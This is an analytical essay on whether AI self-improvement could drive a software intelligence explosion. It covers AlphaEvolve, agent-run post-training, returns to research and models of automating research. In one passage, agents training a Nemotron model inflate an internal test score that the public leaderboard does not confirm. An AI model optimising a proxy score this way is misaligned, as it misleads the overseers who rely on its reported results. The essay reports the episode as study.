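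*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that a model can go beyond its base model's abilities if it trains on a suitable sequence of problems. To see how this might happen, suppose a task has ten steps and the base model gets each step right 10 per cent of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in ten billion attempts, so it can produce the solution in principle, but nobody would ever see it do so. If it first practises the steps separately until it gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it will complete the task in about 35 per cent of attempts.

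AlphaGo Zero is a clearer counterexample to the general claim that reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities, because it started with no skill at Go. But language models seldom have both such a reliable evaluator and such an easy way to practice.

Other work from 2026 points to limits on what a model can learn from its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues cite a study that identified a class of search procedures that models can carry out but cannot internalize by training on written examples. The dispute is unresolved, partly because the answer depends on how many attempts a model gets before it is judged unable to solve a problem.

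If reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable, a developer has to pretrain a new base model to get abilities the old one lacks. The leading developer can't avoid this through distillation, because it has no stronger model to distill from. As a partial substitute, it can show a copy of its model the reference solution and use that copy as the teacher. Chen and colleagues report that the student often picks up the teacher's shorter, more direct style instead of its reasoning, which can make training unstable.

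### Agents that train another model

Someone also has to choose the training data, adjust the method and decide which results to trust. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) handed this work to AI agents, which post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for a public logic-puzzle contest. In each of four rounds, spread over several weeks, eight agents worked separately. One worked on an unchanged baseline, while the others tried different changes to the data or the training method. Another agent then read the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round.

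| Round | Internal test | Public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point, built by people | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had scored 0.87, and the agents' model came eighth out of about 4,000 entries. In round 3 the agents found ways to raise the internal score sharply, especially on puzzles about equations, but the leaderboard score barely changed. So in round 4 the system switched to looking for changes that would improve the leaderboard score even if they lowered the internal one.

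The change of plan is the most interesting part of the run, because a self-improving system will often have to work out that its evaluator has become misleading. But Shi and colleagues had helped the system by giving it a fixed rule that the leaderboard outranked the internal test. Without a trusted outside score, round 3 would have looked like the best round by far.

This was one run with one model on one contest, and people had built and checked the training software beforehand. It was also not recursive, because the newly trained model did not take over the research in the next round. The run still shows why improvement takes more compute at this scale. Two identical training runs can give slightly different scores, and by round 2 this random variation was large enough to hide small gains. Researchers can average it out by repeating the experiment, which takes little compute with a tiny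 model, but each repeat with a 30-billion-parameter model is another full training run.

Agents have done much worse on another test of the same skill. *AutoTrainess* (2026) reports results from PostTrainBench, in which agents post-train small base models. On questions from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, versions post-trained by the models' own developers solved 29 per cent on average. Versions trained by agents running on GPT-5.4 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged between 0 and 3 per cent, about the same as the base models. The developers probably used far more data and computing power, so their results are hard to match. Still, the results suggest that the strong starting point mattered a great deal in the Nemotron run, where the agents needed to add only 0.06 to a score of 0.80.

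### Judging research ideas

Researchers can test a finished model, but they have no easy way to tell whether a research idea is good before trying it. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined how well language models judge ideas in advance. It used 1,099 research proposals taken from papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, with the results removed. Based on the conference reviewers' scores, 641 of the proposals were sound and 458 were weak. Twelve language models judged whether the planned experiments could properly test each idea.

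The last column below follows from the other two and the number of proposals of each kind:

| Judge | Sound proposals approved | Weak proposals approved | Sound share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| Average model, ordinary prompt | 91.8% | 74.0% | 63% |
| Average model, strict prompt | 36.2% | 19.9% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 74.6% | 35.4% | 75% |

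With an ordinary prompt, the average model was barely better than no filter. A strict prompt, which told models to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, mostly replaced one kind of error with another. GPT-5.4 was the best judge with the ordinary prompt but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

The reviewers had seen the full papers, so their scores may partly reflect how the experiments turned out. To check this, 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. GPT-5.4 could recognise gross errors. Its approval rate dropped from 77 to 1 per cent when Ho and colleagues put experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis into 100 sound proposals. The models had trouble with subtler flaws, and larger models were not reliably better at finding them. Within one family,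 the largest model approved more of the weak proposals than the smallest did.

The benchmark does not measure how well people would do at the same task, and stronger models have appeared since. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed. Models' poor judgement of proposals may therefore be temporary, particularly if developers can train them on the outcomes of past experiments.

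Choosing what to work on is harder to train. Chen and colleagues distinguish judging a proposed line of research from deciding which questions to ask or noticing that a question no longer matters. A system with an accurate evaluator could still spend years on the wrong problem.

Weak judgement does little harm when experiments take little time and compute, because a system can try the bad ideas along with the good ones, but it does far more harm when each experiment is a long training run on a large model. If a system chose its experiments as the average model did here, more than a third of them would have designs that could not properly test the idea.

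## AlphaEvolve and the search for faster algorithms

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches for better algorithms. It can test whether a program is faster by running it, whereas a research idea is hard to judge in advance. Some of its discoveries have sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. This is a small self-improvement loop in commercial use. How far such a loop can go depends partly on how much faster the algorithms can get.

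### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the procedure. A user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each new version. The system then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
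3. A Gemini model proposes changes to the parent's code. The 2025 version used a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions.
4. The evaluator runs the new program on small tests. Only programs that do well go on to harder ones.
5. The new program and its scores go into the database, which keeps a variety of good programs so that the search does not settle on one approach too early.

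A single evaluation in AlphaEvolve can use 100 hours of computing time, spread over many machines. This is practical because AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions.

AlphaEvolve can use the scores of programs it has tested to find better ones, because a small change to a good program often produces another good one. When Novikov and colleagues made the system start from the same initial program every time, instead of building on its earlier successes, the results were worse. The no free lunch theorem, which Chollet cited against self-improvement, applies to searches where earlier scores don't help. For example, if one of four programs is the best and the scores of the others give no hint about which one it is, every order of testing takes 2.5 tests on average to find it.

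The need for an evaluator is a more serious restriction. Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers in July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Customers must still provide a starting program and an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve does not choose which problems are worth solving. In the terms of Chen and colleagues' survey, this is bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves against a fixed outside standard.

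### What Google gained

The first four results below come from the 2025 paper, and the last two from an update, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, and a TPU is Google's AI chip.

| What AlphaEvolve improved | Result |
|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines | recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
| Matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini | kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter |
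| Kernel for attention, a central operation in language models | 32% faster |
| Arithmetic circuit in a TPU | removed unnecessary bits |
| Storage rules in the Spanner database | 20% less extra writing of data |
| Compiler, which turns code into runnable programs | software takes up nearly 9% less storage |

These gains are useful to a company of Google's size, but they are small compared with what an intelligence explosion would require. The circuit improvement was smaller than it looks, because tools used later in the design process found the same simplification independently. Novikov and colleagues described the gains for AlphaEvolve's own development as moderate and said the feedback loop took months.

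AlphaEvolve saved a larger share of engineers' time. Tuning the kernel took days of automated experiments instead of several months of work. In 2026, AlphaEvolve found better rules for managing a cache in two days, a task that had previously taken people months. Google DeepMind now uses it regularly in designing TPUs.

Some customers report much larger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. One likely reason for the difference is that Google's engineers had already spent years optimising Gemini's training code, so fewer easy improvements were left.

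### Why a 23 per cent gain became 1 per cent

Making one kernel 23 per cent faster shortened training by only 1 per cent because training includes many other operations. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the relationship. If one part of a job takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then

new time / old time = (1 − p) + p/s

For the kernel, s is 1.23 and the new time is 0.99 of the old, so

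p × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

p = 0.01 / 0.187 = 0.053

The kernel therefore took about 5 per cent of training time, or 4.3 per cent if "23 per cent faster" means that its running time fell by 23 per cent. Even an infinitely fast kernel would save no more than that share of training time.

Suppose AlphaEvolve could make the kernel 23 per cent faster again and again:

| Number of speed-ups | Kernel time, as a share of original training time | Training time saved in total |
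|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 4.7% |

AlphaEvolve is equally successful each time, but each success benefits training less than the last. For anyone working on this one kernel, recalcitrance rises steadily as the total gain approaches a ceiling.

That ceiling does not apply to training as a whole. If AlphaEvolve made every part 23 per cent faster, training would take 19 per cent less time. A better learning method could save far more by making some of the computation unnecessary. Amdahl's law still means that a self-improving system has to keep finding new parts to speed up, and that any part it cannot speed up will eventually take most of the time.

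### Proved limits on algorithms

When a program stops getting faster, the search may have failed or the program may be close to the best possible. A lower bound can settle the question. It is a proof that every algorithm for a problem, including those nobody has thought of, needs at least a certain number of steps.

Sorting is a standard example. A list of n different items can be in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × ... × 1), and comparing two items gives one of two answers. After k comparisons an algorithm can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders, so in the worst case it needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a million items this is about 18.49 million. Merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs at most about 18.95 million. Any future system that sorts by comparing items, however intelligent, can therefore reduce merge sort's worst-case number of comparisons by at most about 2.4 per cent.

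But a program can sort whole numbers without comparing them, for example by grouping them by their digits. The lower bound does not apply to this method, because a proved limit holds only for the kinds of operation that the proof covers.

For most practical problems, nobody has proved that an algorithm needs much more time than it takes to read the input. One example is matrix multiplication, the main operation in training neural networks. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and the best known theoretical method takes fewer than n^2.372. Any method needs at least about n² steps, because the answer has n² entries. The exponent of the fastest possible method could therefore be anywhere between 2 and 2.372.

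Nobody knows the minimum number of multiplications of individual numbers needed to multiply even two 3 × 3 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found one that uses 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years.

AI systems have recently started to prove limits as well as find faster algorithms. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which a computer had checked. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains the result using two quantities that a program can calculate from a square table of numbers. The determinant and the permanent both combine the same products, but the determinant subtracts half of them. Fast methods exist for the determinant. Anthropic's proof shows that any method using only addition and multiplication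 needs at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations to calculate the permanent of an n × n table, where c is some positive constant. For large tables this exceeds every fixed power of n. According to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best earlier lower bound for the permanent was of the order of n² × log n, and it had stood for more than 40 years.

OpenAI published its own proof within hours, with a slightly weaker bound. Both bounds are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations that the best known methods need, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. For illustration, if n is 1,000, c is 1 and the logarithm is to base 2, Anthropic's bound is about 3 million operations, while the best known method needs about 10³⁰¹. Even a major new lower bound can therefore leave an enormous range in which a better algorithm might exist.

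### Conjectured limits, and two that fell

Researchers often assume a problem is hard, without proof, because nobody has found a fast way to solve it. The best-known such assumption is P ≠ NP. It implies that for many problems, such as packing items into as few containers as possible, no algorithm can always find the exact best answer in a reasonable time. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to study such limits. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new results on how hard it is even to approximate the best answer to some problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem.

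Yampolskiy argued that if such assumptions hold, better answers to these problems will come from more hardware rather than higher intelligence. Google's job scheduler is a counterexample. Assigning jobs to machines is a packing problem, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for it that freed computing resources without new machines.

Some conjectured limits concern problems that computers already solve, but not as quickly as people would like. Two of the most important were these:

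- 3SUM: given n numbers, do any three of them add up to zero? The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could reduce the exponent below 2.
- All-pairs shortest paths: given a network with n points, how far is each point from every other? The textbook method takes about n³ steps, and the hypothesis was that the exponent could not fall below 3.

The evidence seemed good. Decades of work had produced only savings too small to change the exponents. Researchers had also shown that a faster method for either problem would give faster methods for many others that had resisted improvement, and had proved lower bounds for algorithms restricted to certain operations.

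*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both hypotheses. Anthropic's Claude discovered the key algorithm, and the two researchers simplified and extended it. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP, at least for whole numbers that are not extremely large.

The method starts from a connection that researchers had used as evidence of hardness. Both problems reduce to a question about triangles in a network, which reduces to calculating selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices. Ordinary fast multiplication takes too long because it calculates every entry, and calculating the selected entries separately also takes too long. The new algorithm uses a recursive multiplication method from 1982 but skips the branches that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams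 had tried similar approaches with different formulas, without success. Because the algorithm multiplies whole numbers, the lower bounds for restricted algorithms do not apply to it, just as the lower bound for comparison sorting does not apply to sorting by digits.

The practical saving is tiny. Ignoring constant factors, the old method takes

n² / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008

times as many steps as the new one. For a billion numbers this is 1.017, a saving of 1.6 per cent. To halve the number of steps, n would have to be about 10³⁷⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. And constant factors matter here. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe those in the new algorithm as enormous, so it would probably be slower than the textbook method on any real input.

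A supposed limit on algorithms can therefore turn out to be wrong, especially when AI systems can try far more approaches than people have. But an algorithm that beats such a limit is not necessarily faster in practice. The new exponents can probably be improved, and later improvements may be larger than the first. Other conjectures still stand, and the new technique does not seem to help with satisfying logical formulas or with the version of 3SUM that asks for four numbers instead of three.

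### How unevenly algorithms have improved

Algorithms have also improved much more for some problems than for others. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) used textbooks and research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the methods for one problem. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved enough to transform what people could use them for. For problems of moderate size, between 30 and 43 per cent of the families had improved at least as much as computer hardware.

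The parts of a self-improving system's own software would probably vary in the same way in how much they could be improved. This matters because, by Amdahl's law, the parts that cannot improve would take up a growing share of the running time as the others got faster.

However, the survey is a limited guide to AI because it covers exactly defined problems and counts the steps needed in the worst case. Training a language model has no exact answer, so a developer can change the model's design, data or learning method and accept somewhat different predictions if the model performs better. Lower bounds on individual operations are therefore weak evidence of how efficient AI training could become.

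### The physical limits of computation

Physics sets a minimum energy for some operations. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses at least

k × T × ln 2

joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws 700 watts and can do about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is about 240 million times the minimum for a single bit. The true gap is smaller, because one operation involves many bits and the chip also has to move data. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu allowed for such costs in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) and estimated that chips made with today's basic technology could become about 200 times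 as efficient as they were in 2023. A different technology might go further, and a computer that avoided erasing information could in principle use less than Landauer's minimum.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) includes Landauer's minimum in a model of self-improvement. Because erasing each bit takes at least this much energy, a data centre with a fixed power supply can erase only a limited number of bits per second, which limits how much computing it can do. In the model, this limit rules out singular growth if the improvement from each unit of computing rises no faster than in proportion to the system's capability. If the improvement rises faster than that, singular growth might still be possible.

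Energy limits mainly constrain hardware, so they would not directly limit a software intelligence explosion. Software improvement would instead be limited by the smallest number of operations that can produce a given ability, and nobody knows how to calculate that number.

### How much room is left in AI software?

Nobody can derive the limits of software, so researchers look for an example of more efficient learning. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) treat the distance to those limits as one of the main uncertainties and use human learning as a reference point. If people become expert researchers with much less computation than an AI system needs, software must have at least that much room to improve.

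The comparison depends on how much computation a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, considered about 10¹⁵ operations a second probably enough to match it, with plausible values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds. Suppose, for illustration, that the first AI system to match expert researchers needs 10²⁸ operations of training:

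| Brain operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Possible gain in efficiency | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 1,000,000 times | 20 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10,000 times | 13 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 100 times | 7 |

The uncertainty about the brain alone changes the answer by a factor of 10,000. If training the system took only 10²⁷ operations, every gain in the table would be ten times smaller.

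The comparison may also overstate the room for improvement. Evolution shaped the structure of a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, and an AI system may have to do some of that work during training. Natural selection has limits, though, so human learning is unlikely to be as efficient as possible, and software might eventually learn with far less computation than a person does.

If AI's efficiency can double only seven more times, a software intelligence explosion would run out of improvements after making AI about 100 times as efficient. That would still be a very large change, since the same chips could then do 100 times as much AI research if the compute needed to run AI systems fell as much as the compute needed to train them. If efficiency can double 20 more times, the limit would hardly matter at first, and progress would depend on how quickly further doublings became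 harder to achieve.

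## Chess, image recognition and language models: whether research effort keeps paying

Even when software is far from its limits, each improvement may take more research than the last. The best-known example is computer chips, where the number of transistors doubles about every two years under Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) calculated that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

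Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. It has fallen by about 7 per cent a year for chips and 5 per cent a year for crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

### Do harder discoveries rule out an explosion?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks evidence of this kind makes an intelligence explosion unlikely. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. AI systems doing research would also find it getting harder, because the difficulty lies in the problem and not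 in whoever is working on it. Even a small fall in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

But the research workforce would also grow with every round, so progress can still accelerate if efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort (r above 1).

Moore's law easily passes this test. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. If the number of chip researchers had risen in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated even though research productivity fell. The American economy fails the test. From 1948 to 2014, its productivity grew by 1.4 per cent a year and its research effort by 5.2 per cent, so r was about 0.27. Research productivity fell sharply in both cases, so a fall alone does not show whether progress would accelerate.

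A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* thought it odd to treat exponential growth as the normal case. By their count, chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level, so one more doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined. Each researcher now adds far more transistors than before, though the percentage increase per researcher is smaller.

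Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the hardware behind it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, protein folding and weather prediction. The chess figures are weak evidence, because a linear rise in Elo ratings is an exponential rise in playing strength. But the general point is fair, since chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. We therefore cannot tell from a high r for efficiency how fast a system's abilities would grow.

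### How researchers estimate r

Researchers estimate r from the history of a field. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. If efficiency doubled three times while research input doubled twice, r is about 1.5.

Chess has unusually good data. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have updated frequently since 2013. They converted its Elo gains into efficiency gains by asking how much faster an old version would have to run to play as well as a new one. A gain of 100 Elo points is equivalent to about a doubling of speed. They fitted Jones's equation to this record and got an r of about 0.83.

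AI research has no such detailed record. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they assumed steady progress. They used the number of papers published in each field per year as a proxy for research input. Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at GovAI, compares several of these results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

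| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Measure of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Stockfish's ratings |
| Image recognition and other computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | average growth in efficiency |
| Reinforcement learning | above 1 | 0.38 to 2.71 | average growth in efficiency |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | average growth in efficiency |

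Tadepalli calculated the chess range, a 95 per cent interval, from the published standard error. The other ranges are 90 per cent intervals. Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chess has the best data and the lowest estimate, but it is a narrow problem and may be a poor guide to AI research in general.

### Why the inputs and outputs are hard to measure

The estimate of r depends heavily on who counts as a researcher. Suppose a new field grows from 10 specialists to 320 (five doublings) while the wider discipline grows from 1,000 people to 4,000 (two doublings). If efficiency doubles four times over the same period, r is 0.8 when only the specialists are counted and 2 when the whole discipline is. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow count often grows much faster in a young field because it starts from so few people.

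Neither a narrow nor a broad count of papers is clearly right, because ideas cross between fields. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, a technique that came largely from computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that work, but adding all vision papers would include a great deal that never helped language models.

Ho and Whitfill also measured research input by OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold. Weighted by their shares of the research budget, the two together grew about 3.2-fold a year, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. These figures imply an r of about 0.96, roughly half the estimate from paper counts. This estimate would be higher if the input included academic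 research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI.

All these estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing quickly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if computing power for experiments stayed fixed, the effective value of r could fall to about a third of each estimate, which would put all of them below 1. The size of the drop depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power.

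Efficiency is also hard to measure, because the same improvement can save a lot of computation in a large system and very little in a small one. When input and output both rise smoothly, it is hard to show that one caused the other. Erdil and colleagues found that the 67 years of American data used by Bloom and colleagues contained only about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent years would. They could not rule out, at the usual level of statistical significance, that the measured research input had no effect on productivity. More researchers surely help, but these data provide little independent evidence of how much.

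### What a small difference in r does

The uncertainty matters because small differences in r build up. Suppose AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, and λ is 1, so that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Then β is 1/r, and after n doublings of efficiency the pace of progress has changed by a factor of

2^(n × (1 − 1/r))

With n at 10, software is about 1,000 times as efficient as at the start. If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

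| r | Pace after ten doublings | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 0.24 times the starting pace | 21 years |
| 1 | unchanged | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 3.2 times | 6.3 years |
| 1.26 | 4.2 times | 5.7 years |
| 1.89 | 26 times | 3.5 years |

With an r of 1.2, progress becomes about three times as fast. With the chess estimate, it slows to about a quarter of its starting pace, though software still eventually becomes 1,000 times as efficient. Every range in the table of estimates includes very different outcomes.

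### Why the tasks left to people come to dominate

These calculations assume that AI systems do all the research. In practice, AI systems take over research gradually, and some tasks are harder to automate than others. For example, Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

Tadepalli's model allows for this by dividing AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. AI progresses in capability, which is the share of tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If AI gets better at a task it already does, that counts as a gain in efficiency. The model holds the numbers of researchers and chips fixed.

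The tasks depend on one another, so extra work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At 0, a shortage on one task holds back everything else completely. Tadepalli uses 0.61, borrowed from a model of the wider economy, because nobody has measured σ for research tasks. Even if AI did unlimited work on its own tasks, total research could not exceed

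staff × (share of tasks left to people)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Compared with the same staff working without AI, this gives:

| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum research, σ = 0.61 | Maximum research, σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 times | 2 times |
| 10% | about 370 times | 10 times |
| 1% | about 130,000 times | 100 times |

When AI takes over half the tasks, people can put twice as much effort into the other half. If σ is 0, research can therefore double at most. If σ is 0.61, abundant work on the automated tasks makes up for some of the shortage of human work on the rest, so the maximum is higher.

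If automation stops with 10 per cent of research tasks still not automated, cheaper AI labour can raise research output towards a maximum but not beyond it. Ideas continue to get harder to find, so progress eventually slows, however efficient the AI becomes. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities that improve slowest come to determine overall growth. Avoiding it requires AI to keep taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough for the maximum to keep rising.

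Taking over more tasks is not enough either, because the same chips have to cover more and more work unless AI also becomes more efficient. Without that improvement, a company with 1,000 researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 9,000 can never do more research than 10,000 people, even if AI can do nearly every task.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion therefore has to meet two conditions:

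- efficiency returns: growth of efficiency / growth of research input > 1
- capability returns: rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input) > 1

The efficiency condition is the usual test of r, applied to the computing power needed to run AI systems rather than train them. Tadepalli combined four estimates of recent progress, which suggest that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

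Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so the capability estimate is less direct. Tadepalli used tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how many hours a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software.

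The model converts time horizons into a share of research automated by assuming that AI takes over the shortest tasks first. Tadepalli used the times people took on METR's tests to estimate how much work consists of long tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45, well above the threshold.

The weak point is that only 15 tasks in the sample took people more than four hours. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks. If long tasks make up as much of the work as Tadepalli's most pessimistic fit suggests, capability returns fall to about 1.4. They fall by about the same amount if σ is 0. If both are true, capability returns are about 0.5 and the condition fails.

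### Why 49 per cent is not a probability

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each with different values for the uncertain inputs:

| | Efficiency returns | Capability returns |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Middle 95% of simulations | 0.45 to 2.52 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Simulations above 1 | 56% | 85% |

Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. In another 37 per cent only the capability condition held, so the efficiency condition failed more often.

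The 49 per cent is the share of simulations that met both conditions when Tadepalli drew the inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Different ranges would give a different share, so the figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

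Dividing the four estimates of efficiency growth by the same growth in staff would give efficiency returns of 1.36, 1.15, 1.07 and 0.10. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that help equally at every scale. Most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from changes such as the Transformer, which save much more computation in large training runs than in small ones. If developers stopped increasing the size of their training runs, the savings from these changes would stop growing. A software intelligence explosion might therefore have a lower r than the historical record suggests.

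The model also leaves out factors that could change the result in either direction. It does not include the need for computing power to run experiments, which might prevent an explosion. It assumes that people always keep some tasks, so it cannot describe full automation. In the model, an AI system that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, although better choices might speed up all the research that followed.

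### A tenfold speed-up in 18 months

Chan and colleagues considered what would happen after full automation. They averaged Ho and Whitfill's results for the three areas of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and assumed that better software currently doubles efficiency every 4.5 months. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each doubling of efficiency raises the pace of progress by a factor of 2^(1.40 − 1.01), or 1.31.
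2. Each doubling therefore takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before.
3. The pace has risen tenfold after about 8.5 doublings.
4. Those doublings take about 17 months in total.

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The projection depends on r staying constant and no other bottleneck appearing.

The tenfold figure applies to software. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden assume that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from more computing power. On that assumption, if software improved ten times as fast but computing power stopped growing, overall AI progress would be about five times as fast as now.

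The value of λ is also a problem. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which Ho and Whitfill themselves consider unrealistic. They hope that the ratio r is still about right even though the data cannot fix λ and β separately. But even if r stays at Chan and colleagues' value of about 1.39, with a lower λ the tenfold speed-up takes longer and requires much more efficient software:

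| λ | β | Gain in efficiency before progress is ten times as fast | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | about 370 times | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | about 3,900 times | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | about 960,000 times | 37 months |

Even the slowest case takes only about three years. The larger difficulty is that software may not be able to become a million times as efficient.

### What happens to r near a ceiling

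Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI will run into computational and physical limits. Comparisons with human learning suggest that software might have room for, very roughly, 7 to 20 more doublings. The projection needs 8.5 doublings with the higher λ and about 20 with the lowest, so software could reach its limits before progress became ten times as fast.

The returns would probably start to fall before software reached the ceiling. Suppose λ − β starts at 0.39, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, and shrinks by the same amount with each doubling until it reaches zero, where r is 1. The highest pace that progress would reach, compared with the pace at the start, is then much lower than if r held steady and dropped at the last moment:

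| Doublings before r falls to 1 | Highest pace if r holds until then | Highest pace if r falls steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 13 | 34 times | 5.8 times |
| 20 | 220 times | 15 times |

Nobody knows how r would change. Thorstad warns against assuming that rapid growth will continue, and gives the example of a well-known 1960 model of world population. The population had been growing faster and faster, and the model implied that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Instead the growth rate fell, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

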